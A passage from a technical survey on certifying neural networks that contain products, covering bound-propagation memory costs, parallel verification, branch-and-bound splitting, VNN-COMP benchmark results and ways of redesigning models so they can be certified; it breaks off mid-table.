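A forward method instead stores linear bounds for each neuron in terms of the network's inputs, so its memory use depends on how many inputs vary. *Scaling #DNN-Verification Tools with Efficient Bound Propagation and Parallel Computing* (2023) gives the storage as m·k·2 numbers for a layer of m neurons and k inputs, compared with m·2 for interval bounds. The layer above needs about 0.6 GB if only one of the 128 tokens varies (k = 768) and 77 GB if all of them vary.

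Shi and colleagues' 2020 method, which mixes forward and backward bounds, uses this saving. On a small model, it took 26 seconds per Yelp example and certified an average radius of 0.946. A purely backward method took 140 seconds and certified 0.947, while a purely forward method took 12 seconds but certified only 0.599.

Convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image, also avoid most of this computation, because a neuron in an early layer depends on only a small patch of the image and most of its coefficients are zero. *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs* (2020) describes a backward pass that computes coefficients only for the values each neuron depends on. With 3 × 3 filters, a neuron in the second layer depends on a 5 × 5 patch, which is 75 numbers in a colour image. In attention, every output depends on every token, so the coefficients are rarely zero.

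### Spreading the work over several processors

In *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026) adapted two techniques used to train large models across many graphics processors to the library underneath α,β-CROWN. They tested them on two processors with 48 GB of memory each.

Tensor parallelism splits both the weights and the coefficient matrices across processors, so each does part of every multiplication. Vorobyov and Ilyushin tested it on a ReLU network with 4,096 inputs and one hidden layer of 262,144 neurons, whose first weight matrix alone takes about 4 GB. Peak memory fell from 26.8 GB on one processor to 13.5 GB on each of two.

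This method gives looser bounds in deeper networks. To choose the slopes for ReLUs inside a split block, the certifier needs their intermediate bounds, and computing those with backward passes would require the processors to communicate at every step. Vorobyov and Ilyushin used interval bounds there instead. On competition networks with 256 neurons per layer, the final bounds matched the single-processor bounds at two layers, but differed from them by up to 5.6 at four layers and up to 792 at six. All the bounds were still sound. Since only the intermediate bounds changed, the results also show how quickly coarse early estimates can loosen a ReLU network's final bounds.

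Fully sharded data parallelism splits only the weights. Each processor stores half of every weight matrix, assembles the full matrix just before using it, and then deletes the full copy. The arithmetic is the same as on one processor, and the bounds were identical to the last bit.

| Fully connected network | One processor | Each of two processors | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 layers of 4,096 neurons | 3.8 GB | 2.5 GB | 34% |
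| 4 layers of 8,192 neurons | 14.8 GB | 9.8 GB | 34% |
| 8 layers of 4,096 neurons | 16.7 GB | 10.2 GB | 39% |

Dividing the weight matrices among processors saved no useful amount of memory with layers of 1,024 neurons or fewer. Vorobyov and Ilyushin explain the limit on savings with a simple model. For d layers of width h and C coefficient matrices in memory at once, one processor must store about (d + C)·h² numbers. With P processors, each must store (d/P + 1 + C)·h², because it holds every coefficient matrix whole and needs room for one full weight matrix. For d = 8 and C = 2, the formula gives 10h² on one processor, 7h² on each of two and 4h² on each of eight, and it never falls below 3h² however many processors are used. The measured savings were larger than the model predicts, partly because the one-processor program also stores data that the model leaves out. Vorobyov and Ilyushin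 tested at most two processors.

During branch and bound, the weights take up little of the memory, because the certifier tunes a separate set of slopes for each case and processes thousands of cases together. For a digit classifier with six layers of 256 neurons, the weights took about 1.5 MB and the slopes about 1.5 GB. Splitting the weights across processors saved no memory, and the extra communication added about 4 MB on each processor. For a vision transformer with about 75,000 parameters, the weights took 0.3 MB and peak memory use was 1 GB, about 3,400 times as much. Vorobyov and Ilyushin conclude that the next step is to split the slopes.

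Tunable planes for attention would need much more memory. The layer with 128 tokens has 25.2 million products. If the certifier tuned one weight for each product's lower plane and one for its upper plane, it would store about 50 million weights. At four bytes each, they would take 0.2 GB for one case and about 100 GB for a batch of 512.

### Why more memory does not tighten a bound

Running the same calculation with more memory doesn't tighten its bounds, which is why one and two processors gave identical results. A bound depends on the relaxations, the ranges used to build them and the tuning, and extra hardware changes none of these. In the chain of x(2 − x) layers, the upper bound from [0, 2] stays at 2 even though the whole calculation has to store only a few numbers.

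More memory can indirectly lead to more proofs by letting a certifier replace interval bounds with backward passes, keep more tunable slopes, or process more cases at once. It can also allow a tighter relaxation. Semidefinite relaxations, which constrain many signals jointly, give some of the tightest known bounds for Euclidean perturbations, but Chiu and colleagues describe them as too computationally demanding for networks with more than 10,000 neurons. Bound propagation is usually looser but scales to millions of neurons.

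Chiu and colleagues looked for a method between the two for ReLU networks. They observed that, once each neuron has its range, α-CROWN adds no further looseness when it bounds a single ReLU layer over the box of those ranges. The looseness comes from the box, whose corners lie far outside a Euclidean ball. For a small colour image with 3,072 numbers, the corners are 55 times as far from the centre as the ball's surface.

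The earlier SDP-CROWN also encloses the signals in an ellipsoid, but its axes have to line up with the individual neurons. A weight matrix usually tilts the ball and flattens it in some directions, so an ellipsoid with those fixed axes can be much too wide. Chiu and colleagues keep the tilted shape and tune the linear bounds to fit it. To avoid the computation that a full semidefinite constraint requires, they replace it with simpler conditions that imply it. On five image classifiers trained without restrictions on how much they amplify changes, this improved verified accuracy by 17% to 57.5% over the best earlier methods, before branch and bound. Their method still needs a version for products before it can help with gates or attention.

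### Why the number of parameters misleads

The networks in the VNN-COMP 2025 benchmarks range from 100 to 138 million parameters, according to Kaulen and colleagues. The table gives α,β-CROWN's results on a few of these benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs that vary | Cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 125 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 129 of 200 |
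| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | one pixel to all 150,528 values | 18 of 18 |
| Image generators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 21 of 21 |
| Fully connected classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 153 of 180 |

The first two rows are the closest to a fair comparison. Both use the same number of inputs and a limit of 100 seconds per case, and both exclude images that plain CROWN could prove. The transformers were about as hard to certify as ReLU networks with at least 30 times as many parameters, although their designers had already simplified them. One cuts each image into 4 patches and the other into 16, so they have very few attention products compared with a language model. The comparison is still rough because the CIFAR-100 set also contains some images with known adversarial examples, and α,β-CROWN found 29 of those, while all 125 decisions on the transformers were proofs.

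Most parameters are weights of linear layers, which the backward pass goes through without error. VGG16's first fully connected layer has about 103 million weights, three quarters of the network's total, and only 4,096 ReLUs follow it. The whole network has about 13.6 million ReLUs, but when a perturbation changes only a few pixels, most of them stay stable and need no relaxation. In attention, adding tokens increases the number of products without adding weights to the query, key and value matrices.

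Having few inputs makes the image generators easier to certify. Each takes a distance and four noise values, produces a picture of a vehicle at that distance, and passes it to a second network that estimates the distance. The property to check is that the estimate stays close to the requested distance. Three tools decided every case, even though some of the networks contain a vision transformer. All the signals inside depend on only five numbers, so treating their ranges as unrelated leaves less room for error, and a certifier can cut the five-dimensional input box into small pieces.

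Size is a poor guide to difficulty among ReLU networks too. The fully connected classifiers in the last row have seven layers of 250 neurons, or 1,750 ReLUs in all, but α,β-CROWN left 27 of their 180 cases undecided. The benchmark's designers deliberately set a short time limit, and some of the networks had ordinary training, which does nothing to keep the ranges narrow. A small network with wide ranges and thousands of varying inputs can be harder to certify than one a hundred times its size in which only a few pixels change.

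## How much does splitting the problem into cases help?

Branch and bound works best on ReLUs, because splitting one at 0 removes its relaxation gap. Products, sigmoids and exponentials are still curved after a split, so the certifier has to choose where to split them, and some gap remains in each case.

For x(1 − x) on [0, 1], the best mix of McCormick planes gives an upper bound of 0.5, twice the true maximum of 0.25. If the certifier splits the range at 0.5, then for x in [0, 0.5] the other factor lies in [0.5, 1], and one of the upper planes becomes

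0.5x + 0.5(1 − x) − 0.25 = 0.25.

The x terms cancel and the bound is exact. The case [0.5, 1] is the mirror image and also gives 0.25.

The position of the split matters as much as the number of cases. A split at 0.3 gives a bound of 0.35, and a split near either end of the range hardly helps. Three equal pieces give 0.278, which is worse than two halves, because the maximum lies inside the middle piece instead of on the boundary between two pieces.

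### Where to split

GenBaB (Shi et al., 2024) extends branch and bound to any operation that the certifier can bound with linear functions. It is now part of α,β-CROWN, which could previously split only ReLUs.

GenBaB looks for the split point that leaves the smallest total area between the upper and lower bounds of the two pieces. Computing this point thousands of times during a search would be slow, so GenBaB computes it in advance for a grid of possible ranges and stores the results in a table. During the search it looks up the nearest range, and if the table has no valid point, it splits in the middle.

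For a function with one input, the grid covers ranges within [−5, 5] in steps of 0.01. That makes about a million pairs of range ends, and the table takes 4 MB. A product has four range ends instead of two, so the program uses a coarser step of 0.1, which still gives about 104 million combinations and an 800 MB table. At the finer step, the table would take about 8 TB. The program computes the tables only once per network, which took one to two minutes for networks with one-input functions and about 12 minutes for LSTMs and transformers.

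If a neuron feeds only a product, this criterion always selects the middle of its range. Every McCormick plane has an average gap of a quarter of the box's area, so the total gap over two pieces of widths w₁ and w₂ is proportional to w₁² + w₂², which is smallest when the widths are equal. But the middle does not always give the tightest final bound. For x(1 − x) on [0, 0.8], splitting in the middle gives an upper bound of 0.28, while splitting at 0.5 gives the exact maximum, 0.25. The criterion can choose the worse split because it treats the two factors as unrelated.

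### Which neuron to split

When GenBaB splits a neuron's range, it tightens the relaxation of every operation that uses that neuron. In an LSTM, for example, each memory value feeds both a product with the next gate and a tanh, so GenBaB adds up the areas of both relaxations when it chooses where to split.

A network may have thousands of neurons to choose from, and computing the true bound for every possible split would take too long. GenBaB estimates the bounds with a shortcut:

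1. During the first bounding pass, it saves a linear lower bound and a linear upper bound on each neuron in terms of the network's input.
2. For each candidate split, it builds the tighter relaxations of the operations that read the neuron.
3. It carries the bound on the output back through those operations as far as the neuron, using stored results for the later layers.
4. It replaces the neuron with its saved bound from step 1, which leads straight to the input, and computes the minimum over the perturbation set.

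An older rule for ReLU networks stops just before the split neuron and ignores the remaining linear terms. Shi and colleagues adapted it to other functions and compared it with the new rule on image classifiers with four layers of 100 neurons. When the neurons computed sines, the older rule certified 9 of 100 images and the new one 56. Adding the precomputed split points raised this to 60. With GeLU, a smooth function similar to ReLU, the corresponding counts were 64, 74 and 82. None of these networks contain products.

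### How the number of cases grows

Suppose a network adds up k terms of the form x(1 − x), each with its own input in [0, 1], and the certifier has to prove that the sum stays below 0.3k. The true maximum is 0.25k, but the certifier's bound before any splitting is 0.5k. Splitting one term's input at 0.5 lowers the bound by 0.25 in both halves, so the certifier has to split more than 0.8k terms, and each split doubles the number of cases.

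| Terms | Splits needed | Cases | Time at a million cases per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 512 | under a millisecond |
| 20 | 17 | 131,072 | 0.13 seconds |
| 40 | 33 | 8.6 billion | 2.4 hours |
| 60 | 49 | 563 trillion | 18 years |

Bounding the 60 terms one at a time would take only two cases each, or 120 in all. Branch and bound needs many more because every split divides the whole problem, so each case combines one half of each term split so far.

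The number of cases also depends on how far the first bound is from the goal. If the sum only had to stay below 0.45k, 60 terms would need 13 splits and 8,192 cases. Splitting is therefore most useful when the first bound almost proves the property. Each of these terms needs only one split, but a product of two unrelated factors may need many.

### What splitting gained on transformers, LSTMs and power networks

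Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on small vision transformers and LSTMs that classify colour images, with each colour value allowed to change by up to 1/255. They first removed every image that plain CROWN could prove and every image for which an attack found a counterexample, then kept at most 100 of the rest. The low figures without splitting therefore count only the images that α,β-CROWN proved by tuning its relaxations after plain CROWN had failed. They are not the networks' overall certified accuracy. The time limit was 300 seconds per image.

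One of the LSTMs, which classifies handwritten digits, came from the PROVER experiments, and Shi and colleagues did not remove its easy images. The power-flow problems come from a separate benchmark.

| Network | No counterexample found | Proved without splitting | Proved by splitting only ReLUs | Proved with GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 67 | 1 | 47 | 49 |
| Transformer, 1 layer, 6 heads | 92 | 3 | 70 | 72 |
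| Transformer, 2 layers, 3 heads | 72 | 11 | 63 | 65 |
| Transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 69 | 7 | 55 | 56 |
| LSTM for digits, 7 steps, 32 units | 98 | 82 | no ReLUs | 84 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 32 units | 100 | 16 | no ReLUs | 20 |
| LSTM, 4 steps, 64 units | 100 | 9 | no ReLUs | 14 |
| Power flow | 22 | 16 | 21 | 22 |

Even without splitting, α,β-CROWN did better than the specialised tools. DeepT proved at most one image on each transformer. PROVER proved 63, 8 and 3 images on the LSTMs, despite its joint planes for the sigmoid and the product.

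In the power-flow problems, one part of the network uses electricity demand to predict how to run a set of power plants. A second part computes how far this plan violates physical limits, such as the capacity of a transmission line. The certifier must prove that the violation stays small across a range of demands. The first part contains only ReLUs and linear layers, but the second uses sines, sigmoids, squares and products. An attack found a counterexample for one of the 23 problems, and GenBaB proved the other 22.

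### Where the gain comes from

After filtering, 300 images remained across the four transformers, and α,β-CROWN proved 22 of them without splitting. Splitting only the ReLUs raised this to 235, and GenBaB, which can split every kind of operation, reached 242. Splitting products, exponentials and other curved operations therefore accounted for 7 of the 220 additional proofs. On the power-flow problems, ReLU splits accounted for five of the six additional proofs with GenBaB's rule for choosing which neurons to split, and for two with α,β-CROWN's usual rule.

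There are two plausible reasons for this. First, the perturbation is small, and bounding products adds less error than bounding ReLUs when the ranges are narrow, so the ReLUs may cause most of the remaining error. Second, each ReLU split removes more of the gap than a product split. Shi and colleagues did not measure how much of the error came from each operation, so their results don't show how much each reason contributes.

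Results on the other networks suggest that products are harder to split than most curved functions. GenBaB raised the number of proofs from 4 to 60 on networks whose only non-linear operation was a sine, and from 44 to 82 on those with GeLU. It added only 2, 4 and 5 proofs on the LSTMs, which combine sigmoids and tanhs with products. The comparison is only suggestive because LSTMs also differ from those networks in depth and structure.

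Splitting also gained little where the first bound was very loose. On two networks for handwritten digits, one with nine layers of sigmoids and one with six layers of tanhs, GenBaB verified as many images as the version without splitting. Shi and colleagues suggest that the initial bounds were too loose because these networks had not been trained to be robust. The gain also depended on the perturbation size. For GeLU networks with four layers of 100 neurons, splitting added 38 proofs at 1/255, 26 at 2/255 and one at 8/255. The sigmoid networks still gained at 8/255, from 16 proofs to 37.

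Shi and colleagues also compared GenBaB with the curved softmax bounds of Wei and colleagues on three single-layer attention networks that Wei and colleagues had trained. Each test used 500 handwritten digits with pixel changes of up to 0.02.

| Network | No counterexample found | Wei and colleagues | α,β-CROWN without splitting | GenBaB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 463 | 406 | 444 | 450 |
| Medium | 479 | 358 | 388 | 455 |
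| Large | 482 | 206 | 176 | 232 |

On the largest network, the tighter softmax bounds verified more images than α,β-CROWN without splitting. GenBaB, which uses branch and bound, verified more than either but left more than half of the images undecided. A certifier could use the tighter softmax bounds within branch and bound, which works with any relaxation.

### Splitting the input

A certifier can also cut the perturbation set into smaller boxes. This shrinks all the ranges inside the network together and preserves the relationships between signals. In x(1 − x), for example, halving the range of x also halves the range of 1 − x. Products need no special treatment, and the linear bounds approach the true output as the boxes shrink. If the output is positive everywhere in the set, a finite number of boxes is enough to prove it.

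That number depends on how many inputs vary. Halving every input range once takes 2^d boxes for d inputs:

| Example | Inputs that vary | Boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 5 | 32 |
| Smallest power-flow network | 22 | 4.2 million |
| Largest power-flow network | 402 | a number with 122 digits |
| Small colour image | 3,072 | a number with 925 digits |

A certifier can split the range of just one input, but for an image this barely tightens the bound. If all 3,072 coefficients at the end of the backward pass are equal, halving the range of one pixel value reduces the amount subtracted there by one part in 6,144. Splitting a neuron deep in the network can have a much larger effect, because one neuron may depend on the whole image. According to Ladner and colleagues, the tool PyRAT therefore splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on larger ReLU networks.

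### Getting more from each split

When GenBaB splits a neuron during the search, it updates that neuron's range but leaves the ranges of the other neurons unchanged. This saves a lot of computation but loses information. For example, two neurons x and 1 − x inside a network might both start with the range [0, 1]. If the certifier splits x at 0.5 but keeps [0, 1] for the other neuron, the best upper bound on their product is 1/3, compared with 1/4 if it updated both ranges.

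*Clip-and-Verify* (Zhou, Chavez and colleagues, 2025) recovers much of this information without repeating the backward passes. The certifier already has linear bounds on each neuron in terms of the network's input. If a case assumes that a neuron is at least s, its linear upper bound must also be at least s, which gives a linear condition on the input. In the example, this condition is x ≤ 0.5. The range of 1 − x then shrinks to [0.5, 1], and the bound on the product falls to 1/4.

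Their program can apply such a condition in two ways. Relaxed clipping shrinks the input box to the smallest box that contains every point satisfying the condition, then recomputes all the neurons' ranges from their saved linear bounds. On a network with up to 1,600 unstable neurons, this took 0.3 seconds per case, compared with 10 seconds for repeating the backward passes. Complete clipping keeps the condition and finds the best bound on each chosen neuron under it. With a single condition, this only requires sorting a list of numbers.

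For example, if two inputs x and y lie in [0, 1] and satisfy x + y ≤ 0.5, relaxed clipping reduces both ranges to [0, 0.5]. A neuron that computes x + y then gets an upper bound of 1, whereas complete clipping gives it an upper bound of 0.5.

Conditions can also come from the output. If the certifier has shown that h(x) ≥ A·x + c in some box, the property already holds wherever A·x + c is positive. The certifier then only has to search the rest of the box, and clipping removes part of the region where the property is already proved. The table shows the effect of complete clipping on three benchmarks where α,β-CROWN splits the input.

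| Benchmark | Cases without clipping | Cases with clipping | Time without clipping | Time with clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 142 million | 5.3 million | 115 s | 84 s |
| ACAS Xu | 7.2 million | 1.5 million | 281 s | 169 s |
| Database and video-streaming networks | 4.4 million | 2.1 million | 1,581 s | 2,846 s |

The number of proofs hardly changed, rising by one on ACAS Xu. On the last benchmark, complete clipping halved the number of cases but took longer overall. Relaxed clipping was faster, at 1,194 seconds.

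The search can be long even when a problem has few inputs. In one task, Zhou and colleagues had to prove that a neural controller keeps a simulated drone stable over a large region of its possible states. Without clipping, the search did not finish within three days. It took 58 hours and 2.6 billion cases with relaxed clipping, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion cases with complete clipping.

On a vision transformer, clipping raised the share of images proved from 59% to 61%, halved the average time per proved image from 22 to 11 seconds, and reduced the number of cases the search needed by about 45%. Relaxed clipping probably contributes little when there are 3,072 inputs. For example, if each input lies in [−1, 1] and the condition is that they sum to at most 0, any single input can still take any value in that range because the others can compensate. The box therefore does not shrink, although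 complete clipping can still use the condition.

### The competition benchmarks

The α,β-CROWN team designed the competition's vision-transformer benchmark. Its simplified networks have two or three layers with three heads each, and use batch normalisation instead of layer normalisation. Batch normalisation uses fixed statistics after training, so it adds no products of varying signals. The networks classify only about 60% of the test images correctly.

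Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN left 75 of the 200 problems undecided at VNN-COMP 2025, even though it already included clipping. An attack with 1,000 restarts had found no counterexample for these 75, so many are probably true properties that the certifier could not prove within the time limit.

In 2025 the transformer and power-flow benchmarks were in the extended track, which held benchmarks that fewer than half of the teams wanted in the main competition. Ladner and colleagues list both in the regular track for 2026, so at least half of the teams voted for them. The power-flow benchmark has also grown, from the 23 problems on which GenBaB was tested to 69 problems on nine networks.

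α,β-CROWN won the regular track in 2026 with 2,344 points out of a possible 2,400. The points measure each tool against the best one on every benchmark, so a high score is compatible with many undecided problems. Vibecheck came second with 2,279 points. Two researchers built it in two months with the coding agent Claude Code, and it combines bound propagation with a branch-and-bound search on graphics processors.

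SuperSimple, a deliberately simple entry, gives a rough baseline for more elaborate methods. It searches for counterexamples, then tries CROWN and α-CROWN, and never splits. It proved 544 properties in the regular track, while α,β-CROWN proved 1,982. Part of the gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and took part in 17 benchmarks, compared with 24 for α,β-CROWN. Most of the benchmarks also use ReLU networks, so the totals provide little evidence about networks with products.

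### Systems with a neural controller

When a neural network steers a vehicle or a robot, its output changes the system's state, which becomes the network's next input. To prove that the system avoids an unsafe region, a certifier must follow this loop for many steps. The physical equations often multiply state variables or take their sines, so they cause the same difficulties as gates. Earlier tools either analysed the network and the equations separately, which loses relations between them, or encoded both as one integer program, which takes too long to solve for large networks.

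*Closing the Loop*, from September 2026, unrolls the loop into a single graph and applies branch and bound to all of it. It bounds a physical equation as a whole rather than breaking it down into separate products and sines. The program evaluates bounds on the whole function at the points of a grid, then fits one plane below them and one above. Any slope gives a valid plane once the program has shifted it far enough to clear all the grid points, so the program can tune the slopes as α-CROWN does.

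Treating a function as a whole preserves the relation between its factors. With grid points every 0.1, this construction can bound x(1 − x) on [0, 1] by 0.2525 without any splits, while the McCormick planes give 0.5. But a grid with 11 points per variable needs 11^n points for n variables, so the approach suits equations that each involve few variables.

The search algorithm, CLIPPER, can split either a neuron in the controller or a state variable at some time step. Splitting a state variable tightens the bounds on every equation that uses it, just as splitting an LSTM's memory value tightens both the product and the tanh. This is like splitting the input, except that the certifier can do it in the middle of the loop, after errors have started to build up. The paper reports significant improvements over earlier solvers.

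## What can be changed in the model so that it can be certified?

When better bounds and longer searches still leave a property undecided, researchers often change the network. Which change helps depends on why the certifier failed. If it has no rule for bounding one of the network's operations, a developer can write the rule or swap the operation for one that the certifier supports. If it runs out of memory, a smaller network needs less. If it returns a vacuous bound, a network whose signals stay in narrow ranges gets tighter bounds.

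### Operations without a rule

Luna, the bound propagator by LeCates and Wu, supports fully connected and convolutional layers, batch normalisation, ReLU, sigmoid, addition, subtraction and a few operations that rearrange values. It has no rule for a softmax, a division or a product of two signals, so it can't process attention or gates. To add an operation, a developer writes an interval rule, the linear functions that the backward pass needs, and a converter that reads the operation from the network file. For a product, those linear functions would be the McCormick planes.

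Kaulen and colleagues report results for three tools on the vision-transformer benchmark at VNN-COMP 2025. α,β-CROWN proved 125 of the 200 properties, PyRAT 83 and NeuralSAT 67. According to the lists that the seven teams supplied, only α,β-CROWN and PyRAT entered this benchmark. NeuralSAT's team had listed only the regular track, which did not include the transformers that year. NeuralSAT computes its bounds with the same software library as α,β-CROWN, and that library includes rules for transformers.

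The other four tools have no results on the benchmark. A team can skip a benchmark for reasons other than lacking a rule, but one of the four, nnenum, is designed for ReLU networks. In 2026, eight of the 13 teams listed the transformers or a whole track that contained them. Bright, a tool from one of the other five teams, so far handles only fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLUs, according to Ladner and colleagues.

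A tool that treats the network as a black box needs no rules, but it is not sound. SobolBox runs the network on sampled inputs, searches for the highest and lowest outputs, and reports a property as true if those outputs satisfy it. On 1,080 sentence-classification cases in 2025, the organisers counted 21 or 403 wrong answers from SobolBox, depending on how much rounding error they tolerated in the counterexamples that contradicted it.

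### Rewriting the network without changing its output

The easiest change is to rewrite the network's formulas without changing the function it computes. For example, x(1 − x) equals 1/4 − (x − 1/2)². For x in [0, 1], a certifier with a rule for squares gets the exact maximum, 1/4, from the second form, while the McCormick planes give an upper bound of 1/2 for the first. The network doesn't need retraining, and a proof about the rewritten version also covers the original, apart from rounding.

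Rewriting can also make certification harder. Relusplitter, a program that generates competition problems, takes a network and produces another that computes the same function with more unstable neurons. For any fixed number t,

z = ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z) + t.

A stable neuron that passes z through unchanged can be replaced with two neurons, because z = t + ReLU(z − t) − ReLU(t − z), and both are unstable when t lies inside the range of z. How hard a network is to certify therefore depends partly on how its function is written as neurons. On the 120 Relusplitter cases in 2026, SuperSimple, which never splits the problem into subproblems, proved 28, while α,β-CROWN proved 96 and found counterexamples for the other 24.

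In a trained gate, the two factors are usually different functions of many inputs, so their product may have no simpler equivalent form. When it has none, researchers replace the operation with one that computes something else, and usually retrain the network.

### Smaller transformers with a different normalisation

The competition's vision transformers avoid the loose relaxation of layer normalisation by using batch normalisation instead. Unlike batch normalisation, layer normalisation recomputes the scale for every token, so if a perturbation enlarges a whole token vector, the layer shrinks it again. The other weights adapt to the normalisation during training, so batch normalisation cannot simply replace layer normalisation in a trained model.

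The designers also reduced the number of layers, heads and patches. The table describes the two networks, which classify small colour images from the CIFAR-10 dataset.

| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Layers | 2 | 3 |
| Attention heads per layer | 3 | 3 |
| Patches per image | 4 | 16 |
| Pairs of patches | 16 | 256 |
| Perturbation radius in training | 2/255 | 1/255 |
| Weight of the interval-bound loss | 0 | 0.01 |
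| Test images classified correctly | 59.8% | 62.2% |

With patches of 4 × 4 pixels, the same image would have 64 patches and 4,096 pairs, 256 times as many as in the first network. Each of the first network's patches covers a quarter of the image, so its attention weighs only four patches. Ordinary image classifiers exceed 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The small size, the normalisation and the robust training may all contribute to the lower accuracy, but the benchmark includes no network that changes only one of them.

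### One network in place of several

NN4Sys, another competition benchmark, includes learned indexes, which are neural networks that predict where a database stores a record. The original design is a tree of small networks, in which the first network's output determines which second-stage network makes the prediction. The benchmark's designers wrote that this switch was inconvenient for certifiers or unsupported by them, and they trained one larger network instead.

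A switch is a gate that only takes the values 0 and 1. With two networks in the second stage, the output is s₁·f₁ + s₂·f₂, where f₁ and f₂ are the networks' predictions, and s₁ and s₂ are 1 for the chosen network and 0 for the other. Both factors in each product depend on the input. If the input range contains the point where s₁ jumps from 0 to 1, the upper and lower lines that bound s₁ must be at least 1 apart there, however narrow the range is. A certifier could split the input at the jump and bound each side separately, but that requires a rule for the switch.

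α,β-CROWN proved all 194 properties in the benchmark in both 2025 and 2026, including those for two other kinds of network. The proofs for the learned index do not carry over to the tree. They are useful to someone who installs the single network, which probably takes longer per lookup because the tree runs only one small network at each stage.

The competition's object detector is a similar case. Its designers started from YOLOv2, which draws boxes around objects in a picture, and replaced its main part with a much smaller network that reads images of 52 × 52 pixels. They trained it on adversarial examples with a penalty on large weights. In 2025, α,β-CROWN proved 61 of the 72 properties, each requiring at least one box to keep identifying the right object.

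### A ReLU network in place of physics

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark replaces the equations for the system that the network controls. The task is to prove that a neural controller keeps a small drone, modelled in two dimensions, stable. The proof uses a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to each state of the drone (its position, speed and so on). If V falls at every step, the drone ends up at its target. The drone's equations of motion contain trigonometric functions and products, so the designers trained a shallow ReLU network to imitate them, which leaves the certifier only ReLUs to bound.

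α,β-CROWN decided all 80 cases in both years, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples. In 2026 Vibecheck did the same, while PyRAT and NNV found 8 and 9 counterexamples and proved nothing. The network has just 275 parameters and six inputs, so even without products the problem isn't trivial.

These proofs assume the drone moves exactly as the ReLU network predicts. Suppose the predicted next state is off by at most δ, and V changes by at most K for each unit of distance between states. The true value of V at the next step can then exceed the proved value by up to Kδ, so the proof carries over to the real equations wherever it shows that V falls by more than Kδ. Close to the target, the decrease in V shrinks toward zero, so no fixed δ above zero is small enough there. The benchmark's cases do not check δ.

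*Closing the Loop* avoids the substitution by fitting planes to the physical equations themselves. The proof therefore applies to the real system, but each equation needs its own grid.

### Training for narrow ranges

Training can reduce the error in a product's bounds without removing the product. Two methods are common, and the vision transformers use both.

- Adversarial training runs an attack at every training step and trains the network on the perturbed images it finds. The network becomes less sensitive to small changes, which tends to narrow the ranges inside it. The attack only tests real outputs, though, so a network can resist it and still have wide intermediate bounds.
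- Training with an interval-bound loss computes interval bounds for each training image and penalises the worst output that they allow. This directly narrows the ranges from which a certifier builds its relaxations, as Gowal and colleagues found for ReLU networks.

Narrower ranges help products more than ReLUs. If training halves every range, a product's largest gap falls to a quarter of its original size, and an unstable ReLU's falls to half.

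The effect grows with depth, so a moderate change in each layer can turn a vacuous bound into a useful one. In the simple model of error growth used earlier, each layer turns a half-width r into 2r + r², and a starting half-width of 0.001 reaches 59 after twelve layers. If training lowers the coefficient of r from 2 to 1.5, the half-width after twelve layers is 0.16.

Training for narrow ranges also limits what the network can compute, because a classifier has to respond strongly to some differences between images. Ladner and colleagues report measurements on six convolutional networks trained with MTL-IBP, which mixes an adversarial loss with an interval-bound loss. α,β-CROWN ran for up to 1,000 seconds on each of 10,000 test images per network. Certified accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly and the certifier proves robust.

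| Images and radius | Network | Classified correctly | Certified | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

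Requiring robustness at 8/255 instead of 2/255 lowered ordinary accuracy by about 26 percentage points. At 2/255, the wide network seems less robust than the standard one, but it also has more than twice as many undecided images. If every undecided image were robust, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%, so the results don't show which is more robust. The undecided images alone took about 35 days of computing time across the six networks.

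The standard convolutional network has a certified accuracy of 66% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. The two benchmark transformers classify only 60% and 62% of unperturbed images correctly, so their certified accuracy can't be higher than that even at 1/255. The convolutional network is much larger, so the comparison is unfair to attention, but it shows what is available to someone who only wants a certified image classifier.

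The transformers provide little evidence about the interval-bound loss itself. The network trained with it is the more accurate of the two, but it also has an extra layer, smaller patches and a smaller training radius.

### Designing for a small Lipschitz constant

Another approach avoids linear relaxations entirely. A function has Lipschitz constant L if moving the input by some distance never moves the output by more than L times that distance. If a designer builds a network from layers with small known constants, the certificate takes four steps, here for Euclidean distance:

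1. Find a constant for each layer. For a linear layer, it is the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a vector.
2. Multiply the constants along the network to get L. The product is valid because each layer stretches the previous layer's output by at most its own constant.
3. Run the network once on the image and compute the margin m, the highest score minus the second highest.
4. If m > √2·L·ε, no perturbation of length up to ε changes the prediction. The scores move by at most L·ε in total, which can change the difference between two of them by at most √2·L·ε.

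With L = 1 and ε = 36/255, a common test radius, the margin must exceed 0.2. The first two steps are done once for the whole network, so certifying an image takes only one ordinary run, whereas bound propagation repeats its backward passes for every image.

A product xy has no Lipschitz constant that holds for all inputs, because moving x by a distance d changes xy by y·d, and y can be arbitrarily large. Standard attention has none either. A version of attention based on distances between vectors instead of dot products has such a constant, but it depends on the size of the input and is hard to bound tightly.

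Menon, Franco and Günnemann (2025), in *LIPSHIFT*, removed attention instead. They started from ShiftViT, an image classifier laid out like a vision transformer, in which a shift operation takes the place of attention. The shift moves some of the numbers that describe each patch to neighbouring patches. It is linear and multiplies no signals, so a backward pass would also get through it without error. They then replaced other parts of the network:

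| Part of ShiftViT | Replacement in LipShiFT | Reason |
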